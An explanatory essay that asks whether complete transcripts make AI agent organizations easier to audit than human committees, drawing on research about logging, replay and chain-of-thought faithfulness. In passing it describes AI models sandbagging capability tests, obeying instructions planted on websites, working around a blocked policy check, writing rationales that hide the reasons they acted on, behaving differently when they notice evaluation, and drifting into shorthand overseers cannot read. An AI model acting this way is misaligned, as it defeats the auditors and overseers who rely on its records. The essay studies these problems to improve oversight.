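# Whether complete transcripts make AI organizations more legible than human committees

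## What is being compared, and what it means to recover a reason

An AI organization is a group of AI agents that divide work, pass messages and make joint decisions with little human participation. An agent is a running instance of an AI model that can use tools to take actions, such as searching a database, sending an email or placing an order. Agents do nearly all of this in text, so whoever runs them can keep a complete transcript of every message, tool call, tool result and line of written reasoning. A human committee leaves a less complete record, consisting of minutes, some emails and whatever its members remember.

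Some people conclude that auditors, regulators and courts will find it easier to learn why an AI organization acted than why a committee did. Their premise is that artificial organisations, unlike human ones, can be "observed completely", as Waites (2026) puts it in *Artificial Organisations*. (The seven-agent system described in that paper composed the text under Waites's direction.) Others doubt that complete observation amounts to understanding. The reasons for a decision may sit in the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how it behaves, and never appear in the transcript. A transcript can also be too long for anyone to read.

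### Why the two bodies are comparable at all

The INSEAD working paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations* argues that groups of AI agents and groups of people face some of the same problems. Computer scientists usually describe multi-agent systems in terms of communication protocols, reward functions and reasoning architectures. The paper instead draws on organization science, which over a century has identified problems that any goal-seeking system with several members must solve. It calls these problems "substrate-neutral" because they arise whether the members are people or programs.

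Puranam, Alexy and Reitzig (2014), in *What's "New" About New Forms of Organizing?*, give one list of such problems. They define an organization as a system of several agents with identifiable boundaries and a goal of its own, to which its members' efforts should contribute. Any such system has to break the goal into tasks, match the tasks to members, give members a motive to carry them out, and get each member the information needed to do the task and fit it to everyone else's. A committee that buys equipment does all four, and so does a group of AI agents with the same job. The problem of motive carries over least well, because Puranam and colleagues assumed human members who want something in return for their effort, whereas an AI agent draws no salary and pursues the group's goal mostly because of its training and instructions.

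As evidence, the INSEAD paper reports that the failures in an existing catalogue, drawn from 1,642 execution traces (step-by-step logs of such systems at work), sort almost perfectly into the universal problems. The catalogue is probably the one that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, which *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) summarizes as covering 14 kinds of failure in more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven software frameworks. The near-perfect sort is less impressive than it sounds, because a category as wide as the provision of information will include almost any breakdown of coordination. Still, it supports the modest claim the comparison needs, that it makes sense to ask of either body who had which task and who knew what.

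*The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) stops short of the INSEAD conclusion. It argues that agent collectives are not organizations in the sense that human ones are, though they divide labor, follow routines and produce joint results. Agent groups depend on context, protocol, memory and tools, whereas human groups depend on motivation, identity, trust and moral agency. This difference affects where to look for reasons. A committee member may back a supplier out of loyalty to a colleague or in the hope of promotion. Agents have no careers to protect, as Waites also says, but training gives them dispositions, which are standing tendencies that can shape many decisions without appearing in the text of any of them.

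Working systems of this kind already exist. *From Skills to Talent* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes OneManCompany, a framework that copies the structure of a firm. Its only human is the "CEO". Each company starts with four agents (a human resources manager, an executive assistant, a chief operating officer and a chief sales officer) and recruits more from a market, subject to the CEO's approval. Projects break down into a tree of tasks, finished work passes back up for review, and agents can call meetings. The framework also copies how firms handle the problem of motive, with periodic evaluations, performance improvement plans and automated dismissal. Other designs do without the hierarchy. In *Agensh* (2026), a system that scales to 1,024 agents, each worker reads the project's shared state, announces the work it intends to do, and settles overlapping claims with other workers by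 direct message.

### What each body leaves behind

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists what a log must record for an audit to succeed: every tool call, external request, file operation, database query, approval and handoff of a task between agents, each with its inputs and results. Even a long log does not let anyone reconstruct what happened if it records a database call but omits the query. The log must also include failed attempts. In one of the paper's examples, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites the message, and a human approves the second version. If the log holds only the final email, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent complied from the start or found a way around a rule.

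Nian and colleagues consider only actions. A complete transcript also includes the chain of thought, the text a model writes for itself while working. The hope that outsiders can recover an AI organization's reasons rests mostly on this text, and whether it justifies that hope is disputed. Even a complete transcript doesn't record what the humans involved are thinking. In OneManCompany, it would show that the human CEO approved a new agent, but not what the CEO was thinking.

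A committee leaves an agenda, a bundle of papers, and minutes that list who attended and what they resolved, sometimes with a vote and a sentence or two of reasons. There are also emails, drafts, private notes and the members' memories. Waites, drawing on a 1991 analysis by Walsh and Ungson, lists the places where an organization keeps its past: individuals, culture, transformations (its ways of turning inputs into outputs), structures and external archives. Only the archives reach an outsider as documents. Much of the rest is tacit knowledge, which people act on without saying it and often cannot fully put into words.

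### An invented example

Suppose a seven-person committee and a firm of 100 AI agents each have to choose between suppliers A and B for the same part. B is cheaper, but a safety report available to both groups found that B's parts fail more often. Both groups choose A, and both records cite the safety report. The committee votes 4–3. In the firm, a coordinating agent divides the work among a dozen others, who collect prices, read the report and argue over the comparison, and the coordinating agent then chooses A. A year later B complains, and an outsider tries to learn why it lost.

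| | The committee | The firm of agents |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | A minute naming A, with the vote | A message selecting A, with its time and sender |
| The reason given | One sentence citing the safety report | The same citation, in many messages and in the chains of thought |
| Material consulted | The papers sent to members, with no sign of who read them | Every file an agent opened and every search result it received |
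| The discussion | A few emails; nobody recorded the meeting | Every message between the agents |
| Private thinking | Seven memories, a year old | The chain of thought of each agent |
| What is left to question | Seven people, if the outsider can find them and they will talk | The same model, if the firm kept its weights and the agents' starting conditions |

The last row makes replay possible, which means running the same agent again from the same starting point, with one thing changed, to see whether the decision changes. Replay has no human equivalent, because nobody can return the committee to the morning of its meeting and remove the safety report from its papers.

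### Stated, operative and justifying reasons

In both cases the stated reason, the one given in the record for the decision, is the safety report. The operative reason, the consideration without which the decision would probably have been different, may be something else. Perhaps the committee's chair had dealt with A for years and would have carried the vote without the report. Perhaps the agents share a tendency to favor whichever supplier comes first on a list. In either case the report exists and is cited accurately, but it didn't affect the decision.

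A justifying reason is one that would make the decision right, whether or not anyone acted on it. If the report is sound, it justifies choosing A even if nobody opened it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a tax on sugary drinks, which may be a good idea because it helps reduce child obesity. The government may nonetheless introduce the tax because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. The health benefit would still justify the tax, but it would not explain why the government introduced it.

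Philosophers further divide the reasons that explain an action into motivating and explanatory reasons. A motivating reason is something the person acting thinks counts in favor of the action, while an explanatory reason accounts for the action whether or not the person saw it that way. Othello's motivating reason for killing Desdemona is her supposed infidelity, and the explanatory reason is his belief that she has been unfaithful. Operative reasons can be of either kind. If an agent chooses A because it leans toward the first name on a list, the order explains the choice, but the agent need not regard it as a point in A's favor.

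The definition of an operative reason raises two difficulties in groups. First, suppose three members of a seven-person committee would have voted for A regardless, three would have voted for B regardless, and the report persuaded the seventh to choose A. The report was then the committee's operative reason, although six of the seven members would have voted the same way without it. Second, suppose A also promised faster delivery, and most members would have chosen A on either ground alone. A would still have won if either the report or the delivery times were removed, so neither made the difference by itself, and an accurate finding has to name both.

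The word "probably" also needs a definition. The same agent, run twice from the same start, may choose differently, so a natural measure for the firm is how often it would still choose A over many replays without the report. If that share falls below half, the report was operative. The committee met only once, so someone has to estimate the probability by judging the people involved.

### Three tests of recovery

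Recovering a reason can mean more or less, and much of the disagreement about AI organizations comes from people who have different achievements in mind. In rising order of difficulty, an outsider might be able to:

1. say what the body did, and which member did it;
2. say why, which means naming the operative reason and not just copying out the stated one;
3. say what the body would have decided had one consideration been different.

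Most work on auditing agents concerns conduct. Nian and colleagues give the auditor five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. An auditor of the supplier decision could answer all five, finding that the right agents read the right files, the purchase followed the rules, and nobody altered the log, without learning whether the safety report influenced the choice.

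Knowing what someone did is sometimes close to worthless without knowing why. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) gives the case of an AI that deliberately underperforms on a test of its dangerous capabilities. The wrong answers harm nobody, but the model's reason for giving them should worry the testers. The paper uses "influence" for questions about why a model acted as it did, and treats them as one branch of monitorability, which is how well a reader of the record can detect or predict a given kind of behavior.

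Monitorability is easy to confuse with faithfulness, which is how closely the written reasoning matches the computation that produced the decision. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that evidence for one does not establish the other. A reader might notice that the firm's agents choose the more expensive supplier whenever a safety report turns up, and correctly predict the next ten purchases, even though the written reasoning misdescribes how the agents choose. The reasoning could also be accurate, but the reader might lack the expertise to follow it.

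To pass the counterfactual test, an outsider who has established that the safety report was operative must also work out whether A would still have won if B had cut its price by another third, or if the report had found faults in both products. This takes some grasp of how much weight each consideration carried and how the body would have handled a case that never came before it. No record of a single decision contains that directly. The outsider can try replay for the firm, while for the committee they can ask the members what they would have done and must then judge how far to believe them.

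### Legible to whom, and compared with what

An organization is legible if an outsider with its record and a realistic amount of time can understand it. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind use the word more narrowly in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They had an AI model score chains of thought from 0 to 4 on whether a person with the same language abilities as the user could follow them. Five models averaged between 97 and just under 100 percent of the maximum on hard problems that they had solved correctly. The scoring deliberately doesn't penalize length, which is sensible for a single answer to a single question. But a hundred agents could each write perfectly clear reasoning and together produce a record that no outsider could get through in a year.

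So the comparison has to specify who is reading and how much time they have. In a weekend, B's lawyer will get an answer from a two-page minute, though possibly the wrong one, and may get no answer from the firm's full transcripts. A regulator with six months could use analysis agents, meaning AI agents that read and summarize other agents' transcripts, but would then depend on how well those agents read. Waites makes a related point about organizations in general, that one with extensive records but poor means of retrieval effectively has no memory of what the records contain.

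Like time, access to the reasoning varies. Li and colleagues distinguish the model's internal computation, the raw reasoning text, a processed version such as the summary a provider releases in its place, and the explanation shown to ordinary users. Each step away from the computation can lose or distort information. A summary may omit hedging and backtracking that would have shown how unsure the model was, and it may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. An outsider who receives only summaries does not have a complete transcript, even if the firm has one.

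The remaining choice is whether to compare typical or best practice. Comparing perfect logs with careless minutes would unfairly favor the AI organization. Many real logs are far from perfect. Nian and colleagues report that existing tools often miss or barely represent retries, approvals and handoffs between agents, and that only two of the approaches they surveyed protect the record against undetected tampering. A committee can record and transcribe its meetings, publish its papers and make each member write down reasons before the vote, though few committees do all of this.

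Better logging of actions seems to add little delay. Nian and colleagues cite Aegis, a tool that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, tamper-evident record of it, adding a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. Aegis records which agent made a call more reliably than it records the chain of agents that led to it, which is a serious gap for a firm of 100 agents. Closing that gap is an engineering problem, whereas a committee that wants a better record needs its members to agree to speak on the record.

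## The case that complete logs make AI organizations easier to understand

The case that AI organizations are easier to understand than human committees rests on five arguments. Software writes the log while the agents work, so nobody has to rely on memory. The log covers both informal and official exchanges, and an investigator can search it. On hard problems, the agents' written reasoning is part of how they reach the decision. An investigator who still has doubts can rerun the decision with something changed.

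Hardly anyone has put all five together, though Waites's claim that artificial organizations can be completely observed comes close. Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, describes companies whose workers and managers are all AIs, and gives this picture a 25 percent chance of being roughly right. The advantages he stresses are that AIs can be copied, distilled, merged, scaled and evolved; transparency is not among them. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a proposal for regulating AI research under a deal between the United States and China, would require more openness than either describes. It would log nearly all the work in special research datacenters, including code, prompts and the AIs' chains of thought, and let the public request almost any of it except the model weights and some data. But that openness would come from regulation, which would also log what human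 researchers do on the same machines. Most of the arguments below come from writers with narrower questions, such as how to prove discrimination or how to catch a misbehaving model.

### A record made at the time

A year after the supplier decision, the committee's seven members would have to reconstruct their reasons from memory, knowing by then that B had complained. Forgetting is only one problem. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) ask how a court can tell whether an employer or a lender has discriminated. Some witnesses lie, and others don't know why they chose as they did, because they chose partly by impression and put together a rationale afterwards. The firm's agents wrote their messages before anyone complained, so the complaint cannot have shaped them. An agent may also write a misleading rationale, but it can't improve that rationale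 in light of later events, provided nobody can edit the log.

The times of log entries are evidence of what influenced a decision. Suppose the coordinating agent told the others at 10:02 that it favored A, and no agent opened the safety report until 10:40. Then the report can't be the reason the coordinating agent first favored A, even if many later messages cite it. Minutes approved two weeks after a meeting seldom allow such an inference.

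The log also includes the agents' equivalent of the conversations that committee members have in corridors and over lunch, which minutes leave out. This is true only as long as the agents have no unlogged way to communicate.

It is harder to log what the humans around the agents do. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) imagine a bank whose chatbot steers a customer toward an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's reviewers need to know which version of the model was running, with which prompts and settings, and who approved it. In many current deployments, that information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. They propose a single ledger that records approvals, waivers and the reasons for them alongside the technical events. Without a record like this, the people in an AI organization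 leave much the same record as a committee does.

B's lawyer could search the log to find which agents opened the safety report, when they opened it, and every message that mentions it. *The Rise of Transparency*, a blog post about companies' use of AI tools, reports that agents can now query far more text than they can take in at once, which makes old and obscure internal communications useful. But the post is about human companies, and a committee that records its meetings would gain from the same tools. Search favors the AI organization only to the extent that more of its deliberation is recorded.

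### When the text does part of the thinking

A committee's minutes record its decision but play no part in making it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that an agent's chain of thought does play a part on hard problems, because the model needs the text to reach the answer.

Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, a Transformer passes information through a fixed sequence of layers. Later tokens can draw on what the layers computed for earlier ones, but a result from a late layer can't get back to an early layer unless the model writes it down as a token and then processes that token starting from the first layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps, each building on the last, a model can complete without writing anything. Beyond that limit,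 the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, serves as its working memory.

Korbak and colleagues argue that Transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and that humans can understand it by default. They call this the externalized reasoning property. The claim about understanding doesn't follow from the architecture, since a model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code. But Korbak and colleagues say models have a strong tendency to use words as people do because they first learn from enormous amounts of human text.

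Training also helps, because developers reward a reasoning model's final answer and mostly leave its chain of thought alone, which puts less pressure on the chain of thought to look good than on the answer. Korbak and colleagues report that models exploiting a flaw in a task, or obeying malicious instructions planted on a website, often write down that they are doing so. Monitors that read this text can catch more misbehavior than monitors that see only actions. Some of this openness may come from a tendency to write out reasoning that the model could have done silently, and Korbak and colleagues can't tell how much. Future models might lose that tendency, but they would still need the text as working memory unless their design changed.

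A current model could probably choose between two suppliers on price and failure rate without writing any reasoning, so the working-memory argument hardly applies to that choice. It would apply better to a production plan with hundreds of interdependent parts. Groups of agents also need text to share information. If one agent read the safety report and another chose the supplier, the first had to pass on the finding in writing, however easy the choice was.

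Even on hard problems, Korbak and colleagues claim only that *some* of the reasoning must appear in the text. The part an investigator needs may be missing, which is why other researchers try to measure how faithfully the text reflects a model's reasoning. Current models' openness about their reasoning also may not last. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) attributes it to "good fortune rather than inevitability" and lists several ways it could be lost. Developers may train models against the monitors that read their reasoning, accidentally include the reasoning in what they grade, or adopt designs that reason in internal numbers and write nothing down. Emmons and colleagues likewise see no guarantee that the openness will last. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* adds that each company has a commercial reason to work on designs that reason without text,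 in case its rivals do. An AI organization built on such a design would still log its messages and actions, but this fourth argument would no longer apply to it.

### Running the decision again

Kleinberg and colleagues concede that nobody can work out what an algorithm will do by reading its code without running it. But an investigator can run it as often as necessary, and can change one feature of any job applicant, such as sex, to see whether the decision changes. Kleinberg and colleagues write that scrutinizing how a decision-maker was built and experimenting on its behavior are "impossible with humans".

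In the supplier example, again with invented numbers, B's lawyer persuades a court to order replays, and the firm has kept everything it needs to run them. The agents choose A in 150 of 200 runs with the safety report in the file, and in 148 of 200 runs without it. Removing the report made almost no difference, although the agents had cited it in messages and chains of thought throughout the original log.

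A's faster delivery might have been enough without the report, so the investigator removes both. When that also changes little, the investigator tests the order in which the file lists the two suppliers, a factor no agent mentioned.

| What the investigator changed | Runs | Times the firm chose A |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 150 |
| Took out the safety report | 200 | 148 |
| Took out the report and the delivery times | 200 | 145 |
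| Left both in, but listed B before A | 200 | 58 |

The agents strongly favor whichever supplier is listed first. When B is listed first, A's share of the runs falls from 75 percent to 29 percent, so the order was one reason A won. B's lawyer could have read the whole log without finding this. The top row of the table shows that the firm chose B in a quarter of the runs even with nothing changed, so luck was also part of why A won.

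Restaging the committee's meeting would be no substitute, because the original seven members remember the case and know how it turned out. Giving an altered file to seven other people would test those people rather than the original committee.

Replay has three requirements, and a complete transcript by itself meets none of them.

1. The firm must have preserved the model. This means the exact version, together with its prompts and the settings that control how varied its output is. A firm that rents its model from a provider may find that the provider has retired it. The outside investigators who worked from about 1,300 agent transcripts in a 2026 incident could not run the main model. Outsiders don't necessarily need to hold the weights, however. Under the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, members of the public could pay to run experiments on models inside the datacenters, and the weights would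 never leave.
2. Someone must restore the environment: the files, prices and search results as they stood on the day. The log can supply the answer to any query the agents made the first time, but in a replay they may make a query they never made before. Taking out the safety report also means taking out every reference to it, or the agents will go looking for a missing document. And Korbak and colleagues note that models sometimes realize they are being evaluated and may behave differently as a result, so a clumsy gap in the file could spoil the test.
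3. There must be enough runs. With 200 in each condition, the one-point difference between 150 and 148 has a margin of error of about 8.5 points either way. The report could have raised A's share by nine points or lowered it by seven. That is enough to show the report didn't decide the matter, but it can't rule out a nudge. Getting the margin down to two points would take about 3,650 runs in each condition, and every run means restarting a hundred agents.

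An investigator could save money by rerunning only the coordinating agent from the moment before its choice, but this would miss any influence the report had already had on the messages other agents sent to the coordinator.

Kleinberg and colleagues wrote about screening tools, which score applicants for a job, a loan or bail, rather than firms of agents. Whoever builds a screening tool has to specify the outcome it should predict, so an investigator can look that up. Agents have written instructions, but nobody wrote down the dispositions they acquired in training, so the investigator above had to guess that list order was worth trying. Kleinberg and colleagues also make their optimism conditional on a legal duty to store every component of an algorithm, including its training data, and to open it to examination and experiment. Without such safeguards, they warn, discrimination could become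 harder to detect than it is now.

### Whether people would pass the same test

Human committees can explain their decisions, but Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, think these explanations show less than people assume. The reasons officials give are useful, but they don't reveal the mental process that led to the decision. Lenders, for example, warm to well-dressed applicants, and a judge who has settled on the fair outcome may then search the precedents for support. When a sentencing judge announces how much weight each factor received, nobody can see how the judge arrived at the weights.

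Courts and citizens accept such reasons anyway, because for practical purposes people need explanations in terms of beliefs and aims, not neurons. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that explanations of machine decisions should be required at that level too, and that demanding a view of the machines' inner workings is a double standard. In one of their examples, a driver learns from an insurer's system that he would have qualified for the cheapest rate if 10 percent or less of his driving had been at night. Replay would give B the same sort of explanation: you would probably have won if your name had come first.

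Zerilli and colleagues also argue that having to justify themselves to each other doesn't necessarily make committee members' decisions more transparent, because pressure to give a justification doesn't ensure a good one. In a 1978 experiment, people waiting for a photocopier were more willing to let someone cut in who gave a reason, even when the reason was only that the person had to make copies. Zerilli and colleagues admit that a queue is very different from a procurement committee. Their better point is that if a single machine turns out less transparent than a group of people, the comparison may be unfair because it sets one against many. Comparing a committee with a group of agents removes that mismatch.

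The psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people tolerate so much opacity in each other because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide (summarized for the British Psychological Society by Young, 2022).

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that AI is as transparent as people are, but denies that this is good enough. The hidden processes behind human decisions evolved slowly and are much the same from one person to the next, so their failures are familiar. AI systems change fast and are built from many different sets of data and instructions, and their hidden processes may lead to outcomes no human would choose. Some of Hill's examples are extreme, such as an AI that turns the universe into paper clips, but a milder form of the argument is persuasive enough. Auditors of human committees know to check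 whether the chair has an old friend at the winning supplier, but a firm of AI agents might have a bias that no auditor has seen before.

Hill's objection concerns how much transparency to demand. Even if he is right, AI organizations could still supply more of it than committees do. Zerilli and colleagues don't claim that they can. Their conclusion is parity, and in 2019 they knew of nobody in explainable AI who had argued that machines had the greater potential for transparency. Kleinberg and colleagues had made nearly that argument by February 2019, but only about proving discrimination.

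### What an audit needs besides a log

People who design logs tend to claim less for them. Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability means that an auditor can determine whether a system complied with policy and who was responsible if it didn't. A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence to determine this, and auditing is reconstructing events from that evidence. They hold that accountability requires auditability, which is a weaker claim than that a log makes anyone accountable. The five questions they give an auditor correspond to five dimensions of auditability, and a log of the supplier decision could fail on any one of them while doing well on the rest.

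- Action recoverability: if the log shows that a pricing agent looked up B's catalog but omits the prices that came back, no one can check whether the firm compared the right figures.
- Lifecycle coverage: suppose the coordinating agent first chose B, the order failed because B's quote had expired, and on the retry the agent chose A. An auditor who sees only the retry will miss the most interesting fact in the case.
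- Policy checkability: the log must allow a mechanical check of the firm's rules. If orders above $50,000 need a human's approval, the check can come out as compliance, violation or undecidable. It is undecidable if the log has no field for approvals, and recording a million other events won't help.
- Responsibility attribution: the log must connect the action to everyone behind it. An entry may show one agent posting a ranking with A on top, and leave out that the coordinating agent had told it to use an outside ranking tool.
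- Evidence integrity: B may suspect that the firm rewrote the log after the complaint. Nian and colleagues grade protection from none, through logs that only allow additions, to logs in which each entry carries a code computed from the one before, so that a later edit breaks the chain. At the top grade the entries also carry digital signatures, which an outsider can verify without trusting the firm's own systems.

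A machine must be able to check the rules in the third item. It can't check "Buy from the supplier that offers the best value," and most complaints about procurement involve rules closer to that one. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that their evidence comes from tools they built themselves and that they have not yet done a complete audit of a working system.

Researchers have tested what an auditor can do when the log is missing. Their method hides a statistical signal in each agent's wording, so that someone with the key can tell which agent wrote which passage. With four to six agents, it attributed 82 to 87 percent of the tokens correctly. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, it scored only 22 to 24 percent on attributing text to agents, though rival methods scored at most about 4 percent. An outsider who receives only the firm's final report on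 the suppliers might therefore learn something about who wrote it, but would lack most of what the five dimensions require.

Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, builds the log into the way agents make decisions. Agents can only propose actions. Only a supervising program can carry them out, after checking each proposal against a list of fixed rules, such as a budget that all the agents share. Every decision adds exactly one entry to a ledger that nobody can erase, and the entry for a refusal includes the rule that the proposal would have broken. If an agent proposed an option that exceeded the budget, the entry would list the budget as the reason for the refusal. That would be the actual reason, because the program refused the proposal by applying that rule. Sterling offers a mathematical proof that the design follows its rules, but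 warns that real software has bugs and that the program will enforce even a badly written rule.

The guarantee covers the supervising program's decisions. When an agent proposes buying A and the proposal breaks no rule, the ledger shows that the purchase was allowed. But the agent's preference for A over B came from a language model, and to explain that preference, an investigator still has to read the chain of thought or run replays.

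## The case that a complete log can still hide the reasons

Investigators need replays because a log may not contain the actual reason for a decision. Sceptics expect this to be common in AI organizations and doubt that better logging will fix it, though most accept that a complete transcript is a good record of what the agents did. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend continuing to use the chain of thought for communication and monitoring, but they object to treating it as an explanation without further checks.

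### How a reason can be missing from a full log

An agent may act on a reason without writing it down. The coordinating agent might choose A partly because A comes first in the file, then write only about failure rates. Barez and colleagues would call this reasoning incomplete. They expect the text to name every causally important factor and describe correctly how those factors led to the answer, but they don't expect a model to write out every internal computation. Incomplete reasoning can still help a reader, because the factors it names may have mattered too.

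An agent may also write down a different reason from the one it acted on. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the car writes in its reasoning that there are no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believe the text will look for the wrong fault. Similarly, if the agents write that the safety report settled the choice when they would have chosen A without it, B's lawyer will spend the case attacking a report that made no difference.

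*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that critics can mistake an omission for a falsehood. A written explanation compresses the reasoning behind it, and it may leave out a cue that swayed the model yet still let a reader predict the model's answer. That is a fair defense of the models, but it doesn't help B much. If the missing cue was the order of the names, the explanation left out what B wanted to know.

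Neither fault is surprising given how developers train these models. Korbak and colleagues see an advantage in developers mostly leaving the chain of thought alone. But as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, this also means nothing in training requires the text to describe accurately how the model reached its answer.

The hardest reason to find is a disposition, because an agent wouldn't normally write it down for any one decision. Suppose a firm makes 500 purchases in a year, each time choosing between two bids of about equal merit, one with its terms in a table and the other in paragraphs. The agents choose the table 390 times. In the transcripts, they cite the lower price in 128 of those cases, faster delivery in 97, a longer warranty in 71, and something equally sensible in the rest. Every claim about the bids is true, and no transcript mentions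 layout. The agents may not be deliberately leaving anything out. Perhaps they find a bid's strong points more easily in a table, so those are the points they discuss.

If layout made no difference, the table bids would have won about 250 times, and luck would rarely have taken the total past 275. *Value Leakage* (2026), which examines models that favor one option while presenting their choice as random, calculates the share of choices due to a bias as 2 × (*p* − 0.5), where *p* is how often the model picks the favored option. Here that share is 2 × (0.78 − 0.5) = 0.56, or 280 purchases. The other 220 split evenly, so table bids won 110 of them. A supplier that lost to a table bid can't tell from the transcript whether its case was one of the 280.

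Someone who compared all 500 transcripts could notice the pattern, but only if they thought to check layout among the hundreds of ways two bids can differ. Suppliers who use tables may also be better organized, so the investigator would then need to replay the decisions with the layouts swapped to test whether layout mattered. Counting choices can also hide a bias. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a study of AI shopping agents, notes that an agent that always picks the first-listed product will pick each of two products half the time if their order alternates, so it will look indifferent between them.

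The example is invented, but agents do have leanings of this sort. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, had two small OpenAI models choose between pairs of software tools. When the two descriptions were identical, the first-listed tool's share of the picks was about 72 percentage points higher than the other's. Praise with no checkable claim raised a tool's share by about 43 points. When one tool couldn't do the job but its description praised it, the smaller model picked the other tool 49 percent of the time if the descriptions were in prose, and 75 percent if they listed the tools' limits in separate fields. This shows that layout can change what agents choose, but not that they prefer a tidy bid to an untidy one, because Wang changed the layout of both descriptions together.

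### What happened before the log began

Suppose replays confirm that the agents favor tables. The losing suppliers would still want to know why, and the log wouldn't show it, because the agents acquired that preference in training, before the first entry. Zerilli and colleagues, who otherwise defend machine decisions against demands for more transparency, explain that a neural network in effect derives its own method of deciding by adjusting the strength of its internal connections until it does better at its task. Neither the developer nor the operator knows in advance what rules it will apply to an unforeseen case. Perhaps the training data included many good business documents with tables, or perhaps the people who rated the model's answers liked tables. The developer might have the records to find out, but a firm that rents the model doesn't.

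In *Distill to Detect* (2026), researchers used additional training to give a model a harmless preference, for owls or for the soft drink Fanta, and an AI auditor then tried to identify it. They told the auditor that a preference existed, and some of their instructions suggested repeating questions to see which answer kept coming up. An audit succeeded only if it named the specific preference, so "the model seems to like animals" counted as a failure. Petri, the auditing tool they used, scores 38 aspects of a model's behavior by default, and none of them gives credit for finding a harmless preference. A supplier's lawyer would start with less information than the auditor, since nobody would have told them that a preference existed.

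Committee minutes also leave out biases that members formed earlier. A member may distrust small suppliers because of a bankruptcy twenty years ago, and no minute will mention it. Sceptics answer, as Hill does, that human failings are familiar and those of AI systems are not. Experiments on shopping agents give this some support. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), 13 of 17 models were sensitive to the order of products that matched on price or rating, and they typically favored the one they saw second. The effect of order among human participants was 4 points, which could be chance, but their products were not matched, which leaves less room for order to matter. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that the effect of position varies widely between models and persists when researchers reword the instructions. An auditor who has learned the habits of one firm's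 agents may therefore have to start again when the firm changes models. Hill adds that if people were as varied as AI systems and changed as fast, we shouldn't entrust our decisions to them either.

### A record that nobody reads

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes auditability from legibility and warns developers against simply listing actions in opaque logs. A complete transcript does much to make an AI organization auditable, but by itself does little to make the organization legible if nobody has time to read the transcript.

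The text may also become harder to follow as agents get better at working together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a possible "legibility collapse", in which agents develop compressed signals, conventions and shorthand that save them effort but that human readers can't follow. It leaves open whether every action has to stay legible, whether tools could interpret the record, or whether the agents could write separate documents for their overseers. The last option would give up much of what attracts investigators to AI organizations, because such documents would be a lot like a committee's minutes.

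An unread log could even be worse than no log. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that people who believe they can look up an explanation of an algorithm feel they understand it, even if they never read the explanation, and then rely on the algorithm more than is justified. The research is about consumers, and it may apply less to auditors, who have a professional duty to read the log. Board members are more like the consumers. They may hear that the firm logs every decision, feel reassured, and never ask who has read the log.

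Researchers can also trust the text too much. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought and estimated that 217 based their method or safety claims on the text being a true account of the model's reasoning. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did so. These figures are rough because an AI model sorted the papers from excerpts.

### A decision that nobody made at any one time

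The firm's log contains a message in which the coordinating agent selects supplier A, but earlier steps may have settled the choice hours before. Suppose one agent set up the comparison with a column for unit price but none for bulk discounts, where supplier B was strongest. Another used A's delivery date as the baseline. A third summarized the safety report and left out a note that B had since changed its factory. None of these agents was choosing a supplier, but together their work gave the coordinating agent a summary in which A was plainly better.

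Replay is poorly suited to finding such steps. Suppose ten of them each raised the chance of choosing A by three points, from 50 percent to 80 percent in total. If an investigator undoes one step and reruns the firm 200 times, A's share will fall to about 77 percent. That drop is well within the margin of error of about eight points, so each step, tested alone, will seem not to matter. Undoing all ten together would reveal their effect, but the investigator doesn't know which ten to undo, and there are more than 10²³ ways to pick ten messages out of a thousand.

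Testing the agents one at a time can mislead as well. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) simulated groups of agents that had to settle on a shared word. Interaction could strengthen the agents' individual leanings, produce a leaning in a group whose members had none, or lead the group to agree on a word its members had initially disfavored. So the firm might choose A even if every agent in it leans toward B when tested alone.

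Human organizations have this problem too. Whoever drew up the committee's shortlist may have decided the outcome before anyone voted. But the vote gave seven named people a chance to say no, and an outsider can ask each of them why they didn't.

### Seven people and a lawyer

An outsider, such as B's lawyer, can realistically question all seven members separately, compare their accounts, and ask the chair about an awkward email. Members may lie or misremember, but conflicts between their accounts show the lawyer what to ask about next. Members can also reject a wrong theory about their motives, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on empathy makes about living people.

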